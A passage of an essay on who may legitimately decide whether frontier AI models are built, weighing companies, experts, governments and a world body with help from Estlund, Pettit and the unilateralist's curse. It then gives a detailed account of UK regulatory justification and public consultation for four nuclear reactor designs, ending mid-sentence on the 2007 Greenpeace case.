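Eight billion people will never all agree on whether to build a frontier model, so whoever decides will be deciding for some who would have said no. Those with a serious claim to decide are the companies building it, bodies of experts, national governments, and some institution that represents the whole world.

Candidates for the right to decide have to prove different things depending on what the decision does to people. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) uses "authority" for the moral power to create duties in others by giving them orders. He uses "legitimacy" for the moral permission to issue and enforce orders, which comes from the process behind them. A state that jails people for not paying tax needs both. An AI company gives the public no orders, so it doesn't need authority in this sense. It still needs some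 kind of permission, because it exposes people to a danger they cannot escape.

### The companies' case

People in a free country may do whatever the law does not forbid. Someone who opens a bakery or writes an operating system does not need the neighbours' permission first, but answers to customers and courts afterwards. If every new product needed prior approval, established firms and nervous officials could block anyone with a new idea. Frontier developers can also argue that Congress knows what they are doing and has not stopped them.

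That last step is weak, because silence from Congress is not a decision to let companies take catastrophic risks. The freedom to act first and answer for it in court later also makes sense only when a court can remedy the harm.

The companies can also claim competence. Their staff see the test results first and understand the models better than any official does. But knowing how a model behaves doesn't settle how much danger strangers should accept, and the companies have a financial stake in the answer. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches a typical person at every mental task. They argue that a board of directors cannot represent the societies the technology would change, and that the billions invested in a company end up determining its agenda. They think the public should decide whether to build such AI at all,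 and they cite human cloning as a technology that societies have chosen to hold back.

The companies' best argument is that someone worse would build the model instead. If a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on, the public faces the same model with weaker safeguards. Amodei makes a version of this argument about countries, writing that "we should arm democracies with AI", as quoted in Truthdig. If the argument is right, a careful company lowers the risk to everyone else by building.

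An earlier case shows how the argument can go wrong. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction and a bomb might be possible. He vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, a reasonable fear that he had no way to check. He confided in colleagues and so set off the British atomic project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, add that Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

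A company that builds frontier AI because its rivals will is also relying on its own estimate of how careless they are, and each rival can justify building in the same way. The argument may still be right, since stopping alone achieves little if others really will build. But it supports one rule that binds every company rather than leaving the choice to each company.

### The most optimistic company decides

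Suppose that training a certain model would do slightly more harm than good, a net effect we can score as −1. Five companies could each train it. All five want what is best for the world, but they can only estimate the effect, and their estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.2. The average, −0.96, is almost exactly right, and four of the five decide not to build the model. The fifth builds it because its own estimate is positive, and the result affects everyone.

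Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When several actors can each go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. If each actor has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and *N* actors judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose the model's true value is −1 and companies' estimates of it follow a bell curve around that value with a standard deviation of 1. Then *p*, the chance that a single company would wrongly build the model, is about 16%. The chance that at least one company would build it is 50% with four companies and 58% with five. The example assumes that no company is greedy or stupid. A company that expects to profit from the model will probably overestimate its benefits, which makes the error more likely.

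Actors who know about the curse can reduce it by sharing their evidence or by each requiring a bigger margin before acting. Under the paper's assumptions, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. In the example, this would cut the chance of a wrong decision from 50% to about 9%. A majority vote among the five companies would be wrong only about 3% of the time, because at least three of them would have to make the same mistake. Scientists have cooperated like this before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and the pause held until scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines the following year.

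These figures assume that the companies' errors are independent. Frontier developers hire from one another, read the same papers and train models in similar ways, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, five companies would be no more dangerous than one, and a vote would not help. The real figure for five companies is therefore between 16% and 58%.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often done good by acting alone, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. A post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made his staff wash their hands, and argues that a norm of conformity would slow progress generally. The post accepts that caution is warranted in areas such as weapons technology. Frontier AI seems closer to these areas, because nobody can undo a lasting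 loss of human control, whereas hospitals could have dropped handwashing if Semmelweis had been wrong. A commenter on the post suggests a sensible compromise, in which people form their own judgments but act together.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If the model would do good, scored as +1, and any one of five regulators could block it, at least one would wrongly do so 58% of the time. Giving out vetoes as freely as companies now approve their own models would therefore replace a bias toward building with a bias against it. A single decision-maker would avoid both biases, but the argument doesn't establish who that should be. Bostrom and colleagues point out that letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias.

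### Knowing more than everyone else

Experts seem a better choice to decide for everyone than someone picked arbitrarily, such as the tallest person. They make fewer mistakes about the facts, and democracies already give them a great deal of power. For example, parliaments let central banks set interest rates and medicines regulators approve drugs.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do better at what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning as long as they can judge its record. A medicines regulator has a record on thousands of drugs, but a body that approves frontier models would have no comparable record on catastrophes, and its first serious mistake could leave no chance to correct it.

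Estlund's objection applies even to experts with a perfect record. He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the contrary inference the expert/boss fallacy and replies to it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a surgeon's skill does not replace the patient's consent. Similarly, if one religion were true, its followers would know best about very important matters, but they would still have no right to govern everyone else, who can honestly fail to see that they are right. Estlund concludes that a claim to rule must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, including many mistaken ones. He excludes the views of people who are crazy or vicious, such as those who believe their race should rule.

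In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that "because I know best", if true, is a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. His objection has some force, since the test depends heavily on who counts as reasonable, and Estlund admits that this boundary needs more work. But Estlund also raises a more concrete worry in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). Educated people may share some trait that skews their moral judgement and that nobody has thought to check for, and citizens can reasonably suspect this without being able to prove it.

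Experts disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, the philosopher Fabienne Peter argues against rule by experts on the general ground that political decisions often concern complex issues on which robust enough expertise does not exist.

Even reliable experts could only say how large a risk is, not whether it is acceptable. When physicists assessed whether a new particle collider, which opened at Brookhaven in New York State in 2000, might destroy the Earth, they had to decide what chance was small enough. The physicist Adrian Kent complained in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists the laboratories happened to consult, and that most people might not share those standards. The collider did no harm, but that doesn't answer Kent's complaint.

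### Whose values are in the room?

The people who study extinction may be less typical than physicists. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that three unusual beliefs have shaped the small academic field that calls itself existential risk studies: that humans should use technology to become something better than human, that we should maximise total wellbeing even by adding more people, and that effects on the far future matter most. Bostrom's early definition of an existential catastrophe includes any failure to reach the highest possible level of technology. On that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major new inventions counts as an existential catastrophe, as does a nuclear war that kills everyone.

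Cremer and Kemp's evidence that these beliefs are rare is suggestive but limited. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, but even the most popular theory reached only about 26%. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 responses came from men. Cremer and Kemp argue that a tiny minority should not have privileged influence over which risks humanity takes. They do not claim that unrepresentative views are false, and they ask for better surveys of what everyone else thinks. They note, for example, that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) ranks AI as the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years but recommends research into safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) without calling for AGI to be delayed or stopped.

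One reply is that specialists are never typical. People who care unusually strongly about extinction will fill the field that studies it, just as people who care about birds fill ornithology, and other moral views dominate nearly everywhere else. Governments can also ignore academic advice. In ordinary politics, this seems to me a sound defence of researchers, but it doesn't defend a company that builds a model, because the public cannot ignore the model.

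AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many influential employees of AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than humans, that view might favour replacing us with them. The essay describes a scenario in which the public votes to keep humans in control, but staff release powerful AI anyway because they think the vote was a moral mistake.

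The evidence is mostly personal and professional ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The essay also relies on a guess by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior. It concedes that perhaps none of the employees it names would endorse extinction. People may not need unusual ethics to gamble on superintelligence, since Bostrom's recent argument for launching it counted only the lives of people alive now.

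The essay's suggestion that the government might one day block utilitarian influence inside the companies is also troubling, because it would mean judging engineers by their moral philosophy. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns against the kind of democracy that makes minorities conform to the majority's idea of what is good. A government can avoid that by taking the decision about whether to proceed away from the staff, whatever they believe.

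### A kind power that nobody can check

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free when nobody has the capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not anyone uses that capacity. He calls the opposite condition domination. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind. Pettit would therefore object to the power held by the people who run an AI company even if they were wise, had ordinary values and wanted the best for everyone.

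People outside a frontier developer are in a similar position on catastrophic risk. Amodei may well mean his promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be made safe, but Anthropic alone would judge whether it had reached that point. On Pettit's account, the promise leaves the public dependent on the company's goodwill, and an equally sincere promise from a panel of experts would leave it dependent on the panel's.

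Pettit's remedy is for the people subject to a power to control it, though each of them need not have a veto. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, build on this idea and name three things people need to challenge an AI company: the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and independent sources of information. The public has some ability to organise, as the coalition letters and protests of 2026 show, but little separation of powers or independent information, because the companies choose their own auditors and announce their own pauses.

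Critics find Pettit's standard impossibly strict, because a large enough group of citizens could always band together and dominate the rest. That may be a good objection to a complete theory of freedom, but it matters less here, because a handful of executives have so much more power than everyone else.

### What elections add

Voters can remove a government, and courts can overrule it. A government can also compel a company to stop, which no panel of experts can do on its own, and a single national decision removes the unilateralist's curse among companies in that country. A government can still draw on expertise, because a legislature can set up an expert agency, define its powers and abolish it if it performs badly, so the experts would ultimately answer to voters.

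Estlund explains why people might have to accept a democratic government's decisions even when they are wrong. If fairness were all that mattered, we could settle elections by tossing a coin, since nobody would have more influence than anyone else. We object to this because we expect voting and debate to do better than chance. He compares democracy to a jury. A jailer may not free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury made a mistake. The verdict binds him because a trial is a reasonably good way of finding the truth. A democratic decision on frontier AI could bind people who disagree with it in the same way, even if a committee of experts would have been right more often.

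But the jury in this case would sit in one country. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote to build would leave out 96% of the people exposed. Elections don't make a Chinese model legitimate either, because China's national leaders don't face competitive ones. National decisions also recreate the unilateralist's curse between countries. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, one goes ahead, and the temperature falls for all twenty. If each country licensed frontier models separately, the most optimistic government would decide for the rest.

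### Who counts as affected?

A natural answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, which political theorists call the all-affected principle. An earlier version is the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard et al., 2025) applies the principle to AI, arguing that the people whose lives AI shapes should help set its goals and the thresholds for acceptable risk.

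The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply, because who is affected depends on what is decided. If a town votes on whether to build a dam, the farmers downstream are affected only if it is built, but the organisers need a list of voters before the vote. In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin concluded that, taken seriously, the principle would give nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. That conclusion is accurate for catastrophic risk, though it is usually treated as a problem for the principle. Building a model that might kill everyone affects everyone, and so does refusing to build it if it might have cured their diseases.

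Bostrom and colleagues consider a narrower electorate, limited to those who could carry out the project. This group is easy to identify, but it leaves out people who could have acquired the ability and didn't because they thought the project was a bad idea. For frontier AI, it would exclude researchers who refused on principle to join a developer, which would bias the vote towards building.

Foreigners are the easier part of the problem because they exist, have opinions and could vote or send delegates if some institution let them. A farmer in Kenya would be exposed to the danger that an American licensing law permits. That exposure needs justifying even if the United States owes him no vote, as one can argue under the all-subjected principle, which says a state owes a vote only to people who must obey its laws.

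Future people cannot vote, so someone would have to speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, though the office advises public bodies and has no veto over them. A representative would have a much harder job with frontier AI. If humanity dies out, future people never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether that wrongs them. If a superintelligence goes well, they might gain more than anyone. The representative would therefore vote based on her own moral theory, which raises Cremer and Kemp's complaint again. Perhaps she could confidently claim only that future people would want some choice left to them, which is a reason against irreversible steps in either direction.

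### A body that speaks for the world

Only a world body could include everyone who bears the risk. In 2016, according to Truthdig, Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board, because he would resent the decision-makers if he weren't one of them. OpenAI never set up the board.

Existing international institutions are poorly suited to deciding for everyone. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and many delegates represent governments that nobody elected. The Security Council can bind states, but any one of its five permanent members can block a resolution. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one actor can go ahead alone. China and the United States, which have the leading developers,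 both hold that veto.

A new body strong enough to stop every training run on Earth would raise Pettit's problem again, and nobody could escape its authority by moving abroad. Subsidiarity, a principle Rost discusses, would help limit this problem by assigning each decision to the lowest level able to handle it effectively. A world body might then set only the limit on risks that cross borders, such as extinction, and leave the uses of AI to national governments. A treaty among the few countries that can train frontier models would be easier to reach, and would remove the curse if they all kept to it, but it would leave most of the world without a vote. Some have proposed a global citizens' assembly to give those people a say, though it would need some authority to act on its advice.

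National governments have a better claim to decide than any other existing candidate, because only they combine elections with the power to enforce a decision. They have a good claim to decide for their own companies and citizens, but an incomplete one for everyone else, because an elected government's approval of a frontier model would not mean that foreigners had agreed to it.

### The case against "democratising AI"

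People who want governments to decide may still doubt that the public should take part directly. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that broader participation meets no real demand for legitimacy and duplicates existing governance. He adds that it takes people's time and money, which creates new injustices, and that it can be morally short-sighted. He also thinks it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. He would rather make the agencies and executives that act for the public more democratic.

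Himmelreich's objections are persuasive for most software, such as spam filters, but they carry less weight for a go/no-go decision on a frontier model. A demand for legitimacy clearly arises when a company puts everyone's life at risk, and there is no existing public decision for participation to duplicate. Gathering a few hundred people once would also cost a tiny fraction of what a developer spends on training. But his preferred remedy fits frontier AI well. An agency that could refuse a training run and answered to an elected legislature would do more for the public than any number of meetings whose results a company could ignore.

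Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply to sceptics of participation that people are owed a hearing because it treats them as equals, even when it doesn't improve the decision. They cite an experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants did not think the algorithm fairer after learning how it worked, but they did after being allowed to discuss and change the division, although 80% of the groups left it as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the participants may simply have discovered that the division was already good. Another limitation is that the experiment measured whether people felt fairly treated, and a company could produce that feeling without giving up any power.

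*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) describes eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but acknowledges that democratising AI may have drawbacks. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Himmelreich says the question is less whether to democratise AI than how, and his answer depends on public agencies.

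## How does the UK consult before approving a reactor design?

In the United Kingdom, nobody may operate a new kind of nuclear reactor until a minister has decided that its benefits outweigh the harm its radiation may do to people's health. The law calls this step regulatory justification. American law requires no such go/no-go decision for frontier AI models. UK ministers have so far made this decision for four reactor designs, and they approved all four after consulting the public on each.

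The principle comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, a scientific body whose advice shapes radiation law around the world. Even a small dose of radiation may slightly raise a person's risk of cancer, so the commission holds that nobody should introduce an activity that exposes people to radiation unless it brings an overall benefit. Two further principles require those who carry out the activity to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable and within fixed limits.

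### The test and who applies it

*The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* put the principle into British law. The regulations require a decision on each new "class or type of practice". A practice is a human activity that can increase people's exposure to radiation, such as generating nuclear power, X-raying pipeline welds, or flying aircraft, whose crews receive extra radiation at altitude. Each decision covers a whole class, so a firm doesn't need a new one for every X-ray machine.

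Nuclear power as a whole would be a very broad class for a single justification decision. Reactor designs can differ substantially in their benefits and harms, so they may need separate decisions, according to *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019), guidance from BEIS, then the government's business and energy department. One decision could still cover several similar designs. Each decision must also consider the reactors' waste and decommissioning, because these never get a decision of their own.

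A class is justified if its benefit to individuals or society outweighs the harm to health that it may cause. In practice ministers weigh more than radiation. They count low-carbon electricity, secure supplies and jobs in favour of a reactor, and accidents, waste, damage to wildlife and the threat of terrorism against it. The law has no formula for weighing tonnes of carbon dioxide against cases of cancer. When the Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) approved a Japanese design, the energy secretary admitted to balancing things "not obviously comparable in their substance and effect" but did not find this an obstacle, according to DECC's *The Secretary of State's decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification* (2014). Such a judgement is partly political, which is a good reason for an elected minister to make it. The reactor also doesn't have to be the best option,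 so it could be justified even if wind farms would supply the same electricity with no radiation.

Anyone may apply for a decision. The Nuclear Industry Association, the trade body for the civil nuclear industry, made the application for all four designs. World Nuclear News' *Regulatory justification for Rolls‑Royce SMR* (2026) explains that the association often applies because a decision does not belong to the reactor's designer and anyone may rely on it.

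For new reactors, the decision-maker, known as the Justifying Authority, is a Secretary of State in the UK government. The decision covers the whole UK, including Scotland, although the Scottish Government opposes new reactors of the present kind and can block their construction there. In 2010 and 2014 the energy secretary, who was also in charge of nuclear policy, made the decision. A 2018 amendment barred anyone connected with promoting a practice from ruling on it, and the job has since passed to the environment secretary, who heads the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra). The two secretaries run separate departments, but they sit in the same Cabinet and must defend its policies.

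Before deciding, the Secretary of State must consult the regulators responsible for nuclear safety, workplace safety, food, public health and the environment. The Regulations allow the Secretary of State to consult anyone else, but do not require a public consultation. The Secretary of State must also take whatever steps seem appropriate to tell people about a proposed decision that is likely to affect them.

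A positive decision takes effect through further regulations, which ministers lay before Parliament in draft. Both Houses must approve the draft, which they normally cannot amend. They very rarely reject such drafts.

Justification is a yes-or-no decision about a design in general. Before building, a developer still needs a nuclear site licence, environmental permits and planning consent, and the public can comment on a particular site at the planning stage. Of the four approved designs, only the EPR is under construction in Britain, at Hinkley Point C in Somerset and Sizewell C in Suffolk. If new and important evidence appears, the Regulations allow ministers to review an already approved class of practice and set a date by which everyone must stop it.

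### The AP1000 and the EPR, 2008–2010

The first two designs were the AP1000, from the American company Westinghouse, and the EPR, from the French company Areva. The consultations on them took over three years. In May 2007 the government asked for views on how justification should work, while also consulting on whether to allow new nuclear power stations in principle. It published the Nuclear Industry Association's application for comment in December 2008 and its proposed decisions in November 2009.

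The December 2008 consultation invited comments on everything the application covered and asked how the government should involve the public at the next stage. The UK government's *Statement by the Secretary of State on provision in Regulation 17(1)*, from October 2010, reports that respondents supported public events but offered no detailed ideas about the format. A number asked for a public inquiry, chaired by someone independent of the government, to make the decision open and transparent. The statement does not give the total number of respondents.

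They got a meeting on 19 January 2010 with the regulators, the applicant and officials. Several people used it to argue for an inquiry. Some raised other concerns with the officials, but nobody directly questioned the regulators or the applicant.

Labour ministers ran these consultations, but a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took office in May 2010 and made the decision. The new energy secretary, Chris Huhne, approved both designs, although his party, the Liberal Democrats, had opposed new nuclear power stations in its manifesto. The government's *Regulatory Justification decisions on nuclear reactors*, published on 18 October 2010, included two documents of more than 170 pages each. Parliament approved the regulations that autumn.

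### Why there was no public inquiry

Regulation 17(1) allows the Justifying Authority to hold "an inquiry or other hearing" if this seems expedient. In an inquiry, unlike a consultation, the person in charge can summon witnesses and take evidence on oath, and objectors can usually cross-examine the applicant's experts. The inquiry into an earlier British reactor, Sizewell B, sat for 340 days between 1983 and 1985, and its inspector then recommended approval. However, the Regulations do not guarantee an independent chair and would even let the minister hold the inquiry in person.

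Huhne decided against an inquiry. He argued that its purpose would be to help the minister make the final decision, and that after three consultations he had enough information and further comments were unlikely to add much. Some respondents had wanted the evidence tested by cross-examination. Huhne thought this unnecessary because the regulators, a firm of consultants and a group of independent experts had all advised on the application and the replies. An inquiry would also have been costly, and companies needed a decision without undue delay to plan their investments.

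An inquiry can do more than inform the minister, so a minister who already feels well informed may still have reason to hold one. The respondents who asked for an independent chair were worried about who was judging the evidence as well as how much of it there was. Huhne was ruling on the adequacy of a process run by the energy department, which was also promoting the technology.

The argument about cross-examination is also weak. Officials who summarise written replies choose how fully to answer each one, whereas a witness under cross-examination can be pressed with further questions. The quiet meeting in January helps Huhne's case a little, since people who could have questioned the regulators did not, but a single meeting gives objectors far less time to prepare than an inquiry. A year's inquiry might not have caused any delay, because EDF, the company behind Hinkley Point C, did not commit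 to building it until 2016, though Huhne could not have known that in 2010.

### The UK ABWR, 2013–2014

In 2013 the Nuclear Industry Association applied again, this time for the UK Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Hitachi-GE design that Horizon Nuclear Power planned to build. Two years earlier, three boiling water reactors of a much older design had melted down at Fukushima in Japan.

DECC consulted twice, first on the application and then on the proposed decision, and approved the design in December 2014. For each subject, its decision document summarises the replies to the first consultation, then those to the second, and then gives the Secretary of State's view. Someone who raised the same objection both times could therefore see what DECC thought of it at each stage. The subjects include Fukushima, studies of radiation and health, the cost of accidents, compensation for victims, the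 reliability of uranium supplies, and the disposal of spent fuel.

DECC's main answer on health was that the potential harm was small, well understood and controlled by an effective regulator. In normal operation, the yearly radiation dose to the public would pose a risk too small to detect against everyone's overall exposure. For accidents, DECC relied on the design's safety features and on the regulators to reduce the risk of a radioactive release.

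The reactor was never built in Britain. Hitachi abandoned its project at Wylfa, on the Welsh island of Anglesey, in 2020, and the government bought the site back for £160 million in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

### The Rolls-Royce reactor, 2024–2026

Manufacturers build small modular reactors largely in factories, in standard sections, and assemble them on site. The Rolls-Royce version is a pressurised water reactor, like Sizewell B, and would produce 470 megawatts of electricity. The Nuclear Industry Association applied for a decision on it in July 2024. In September, the nuclear safety regulator agreed that the application described a new kind of practice (ONR, 2024). Defra then asked the applicant for more information in November 2024 and April 2025 before showing the application to the public.

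The public consultation ran for eight weeks, from 6 October to 1 December 2025. Defra's *Consultation on the Nuclear Industry Association's application for Regulatory Justification* (2025) put three questions:

1. Did people agree that the reactor belonged to a new class or type of practice?
2. Was the proposed definition of that class suitable for a decision?
3. Was the information in the application suitable for weighing the reactor's benefits against its harms?

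None of the three questions asked whether the benefits outweighed the harms, so someone who thought the reactor was a bad idea could honestly have answered yes to all of them. Nuclear policy and the siting of reactors were out of scope, and Defra warned that it would not consider replies that strayed from the questions.

The government had also taken steps towards buying the reactor. In June 2025, Great British Energy – Nuclear, a state-owned company, chose Rolls-Royce as its preferred bidder, subject to final approvals. In November, while the consultation was still open, the government named Wylfa as the site for the first three reactors. Defra's minister was formally free to refuse, but it is less clear whether the plans were still at the "formative stage" that English courts look for in a consultation, because refusal would have disrupted a project that the rest of the government had already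 announced.

Defra received 50 responses, about one for every 1.4 million people in the UK. Of these, 40 came from individuals and 10 from organisations or community groups. Just over half of respondents agreed that the class was new, about a fifth thought it was an existing one, and a similar share were unsure. About 35 respondents (70%) answered yes to each of the other two questions.

The UK government's *Justification decision on the Rolls Royce SMR* sets out the objections and Defra's answers to them. The main ones were these:

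| Objection | Responses | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation could harm people's health | 5 | The government's expert committee has found no clear evidence of harm to people living near nuclear sites |
| The reactor would affect rivers, lakes or the sea | 4 | Environmental regulators must approve the measures to limit this before any development proceeds |
| The project could prove too expensive | 3 | The social and economic benefits outweigh the public funding |
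| Mining uranium takes a lot of energy | 1 | Emissions over a nuclear plant's whole life are still about as low as those of renewables |
| Britain has nowhere to bury its most dangerous waste | Several | The search for a site has begun, and spent fuel can stay safely in storage for decades |
| Smaller reactors may leave more spent fuel for the power they produce | Some | The amount may be slightly higher but will be broadly similar |
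| Terrorists or floods could threaten the plant | Some | Each site will need flood defences and a security plan that the regulator approves |

Defra conceded that large reactors will probably have lower lifetime carbon emissions than the Rolls-Royce one, and that a single Rolls-Royce reactor will produce more high-level waste for each unit of energy. It judged both differences too small to matter.

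It gave the average radiation dose in Britain as 2.6 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources, with less than 0.3% coming from nuclear power and all other artificial sources except medicine combined. A new reactor may add no more than 0.3 millisieverts a year for the people most exposed to it, about a ninth of the average dose.

The answers on accidents and cost are less satisfying. Defra cites a 2017 study's estimate that a large nuclear accident in Britain would cost tens of billions of pounds, and accepts that nobody can yet fully quantify the radiation from an accident. It relies on the safety systems and the regulators to keep the risk low. That is reasonable, since the regulators can refuse a licence, but they decide whether a reactor is safe enough, not whether Britain needs it. A respondent who thinks no amount of electricity is worth even a remote chance of a large accident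 learns only that the chance is remote. Defra also accepts that it cannot yet determine the price of the electricity, so it is hard to see how it could be sure that the benefits outweigh the public funding.

Defra's replies also relied on the reactor being both new and familiar. Defra told respondents who thought it much like existing pressurised water reactors that Britain has no small modular reactors in operation and that the design differs from the large ones. It cited long experience with pressurised water reactors when respondents worried about reliability and waste. These replies can both be true, and calling the reactor new was the cautious choice, because otherwise there would have been no assessment.

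### Did the replies change anything?

The consultation does not seem to have changed the Rolls-Royce decision. Emma Reynolds, the environment secretary, approved the reactor on 13 March 2026, according to Defra's *Nuclear justification approved for Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor* (2026). The government concluded that the consultation had revealed no gaps in the information that would prevent an assessment. That may be partly because officials had already found the gaps and made the applicant fill them.

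The definition of the practice changed before the public replied. The application asked for approval of a reactor using "oxide fuel", the wording that the government had accepted for the AP1000 and the UK ABWR. The ONR's letter of September 2024 and the opening part of the consultation document use the same term. Three pages later, the second question uses "uranium dioxide fuel", in a definition that Defra attributes to Rolls-Royce SMR Limited, and the approved definition keeps those words. This wording is narrower because it excludes mixed oxide fuel, which contains plutonium. The decision document does not explain the change. It adds a note that "power" means the reactor's heat output, which a plant could use for heating as well as electricity, but does not link the note to any response.

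The UK government's *Rolls-Royce small modular reactor* (2025), the official page for the consultation, reports that most respondents thought the proposed definition the most appropriate one. A few asked for a narrower definition that would specify, for example, where the reactor would stand or whether it would take its cooling water from a river or the sea. Defra declined, saying that other regulators assess local impacts later and that a general definition kept some flexibility.

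Defra had promised "another public consultation on the draft decision", due in early 2026, which might have given the public more to challenge. Instead it went straight to the final decision. It said that the law did not require a second consultation and that the benefits so clearly outweighed the harms that holding one "would not serve a useful purpose" or be a good use of public money.

This is the weakest reasoning in the document, although the sums at stake were small and, if the first round is any guide, the second might have drawn only a few dozen replies. In 2009 and 2014 respondents could see how the government proposed to weigh a reactor's benefits against its harms before the decision was final. In 2026 they saw only the industry's application, so nobody outside government and the bodies it consulted could challenge, say, Defra's conclusion that extra high-level waste was acceptable.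 A minister's confidence in a draft is also a poor reason not to show it to people, because a seriously flawed draft can look just as convincing to its author. Ministers also had reason to be careful with such promises, because the High Court had ruled against the government in 2007 for breaking one about nuclear policy.

Parliament had the final say on the regulations, which ministers laid on 3 June and a House of Lords committee debated on 7 July. Westminster Brief's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) reproduces the debate, in which only three people spoke and none opposed the reactor. The minister cited the 50 responses as part of a "thorough and proportionate" process and did not mention the cancelled consultation. Baroness Grender, for the Liberal Democrats, supported the regulations on the understanding that they do "not authorise a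 single spade in the ground", and asked how the government would stop nuclear projects from slowing down renewables. Lord Roborough, for the Conservatives, asked what the electricity would cost. The minister replied that the government considers cost-effectiveness separately from justification.

Respondents who wanted an inquiry in the 2010 round did not get one either. All four designs passed, although that alone does not show that officials ignored the replies. Companies are unlikely to pay for an application they expect to fail, and a consultation can be useful by confirming that nobody has a better argument. But when the government asks mainly for missing information, the replies will rarely change its mind about what is worth the risk.

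### One decision for many reactors

The public may get fewer chances to comment in future. In November 2025 the government-commissioned Nuclear Regulatory Review recommended simplifying justification. Truman's *Rolls‑Royce SMR receives positive justification decision* describes two of its proposals. Ministers would declare all light water reactors that run on low-enriched uranium oxide to be justified, including all four designs approved so far. New legislation would also treat any reactor as justified once it had received planning permission or a site licence, or passed the second stage of the regulators' design assessment.

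The government agreed with the aim but proposed its own plan. Great British Energy – Nuclear will help prepare a single application for all light water reactors, and the government has not ruled out legislation if that does too little. Great British Energy – Nuclear is a state-owned company that intends to buy such reactors, so it would be helping to make the case for them to a government department.

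A single application for light water reactors has some merit because they share most of their benefits and hazards, and one large consultation on whether Britain should have them might attract more than 50 replies. But if the consultation asked only whether the paperwork was adequate, it would waste that opportunity, and the public might not be consulted again at this stage on later designs in the class.

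## Did consultation change the UK's return to nuclear power?

All four reactor approvals followed a decision, announced in January 2008, to let energy companies build nuclear power stations in Britain again. The government needed two attempts to make that decision lawfully, and campaigners still dispute whether the second was more open than the first.

In 2003 ministers proposed no new nuclear power stations. They called the economics of nuclear power unattractive and noted that the problem of radioactive waste still needed solving. They did not rule out new stations for ever, but promised "the fullest public consultation" and a new white paper (a formal statement of government policy) before any decision to build. *Meeting the Energy Challenge* (2008), a white paper from the Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform, reprints what they wrote.

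Tony Blair's government reopened the question in November 2005. It consulted for 12 weeks in early 2006, and in July it announced that nuclear power had a role in Britain's future electricity supply. The campaign group Greenpeace went to the High Court and argued that the government had broken its promise.

### What the court required

Mr Justice Sullivan ruled for Greenpeace on 15 February 2007. English judges seldom ask whether a government policy is wise, but they will examine how a public authority consulted, whether it had to consult or chose to. In *Power hungry*, the lawyers Thornton and Edwards explain that the 2003 promise mattered because it gave Greenpeace and everyone else a "legitimate expectation", which in English law means that a public body must normally follow a procedure it has clearly promised to follow. Sullivan added that the government would probably have owed the public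 the same consultation without the promise, because the United Kingdom had joined the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions.

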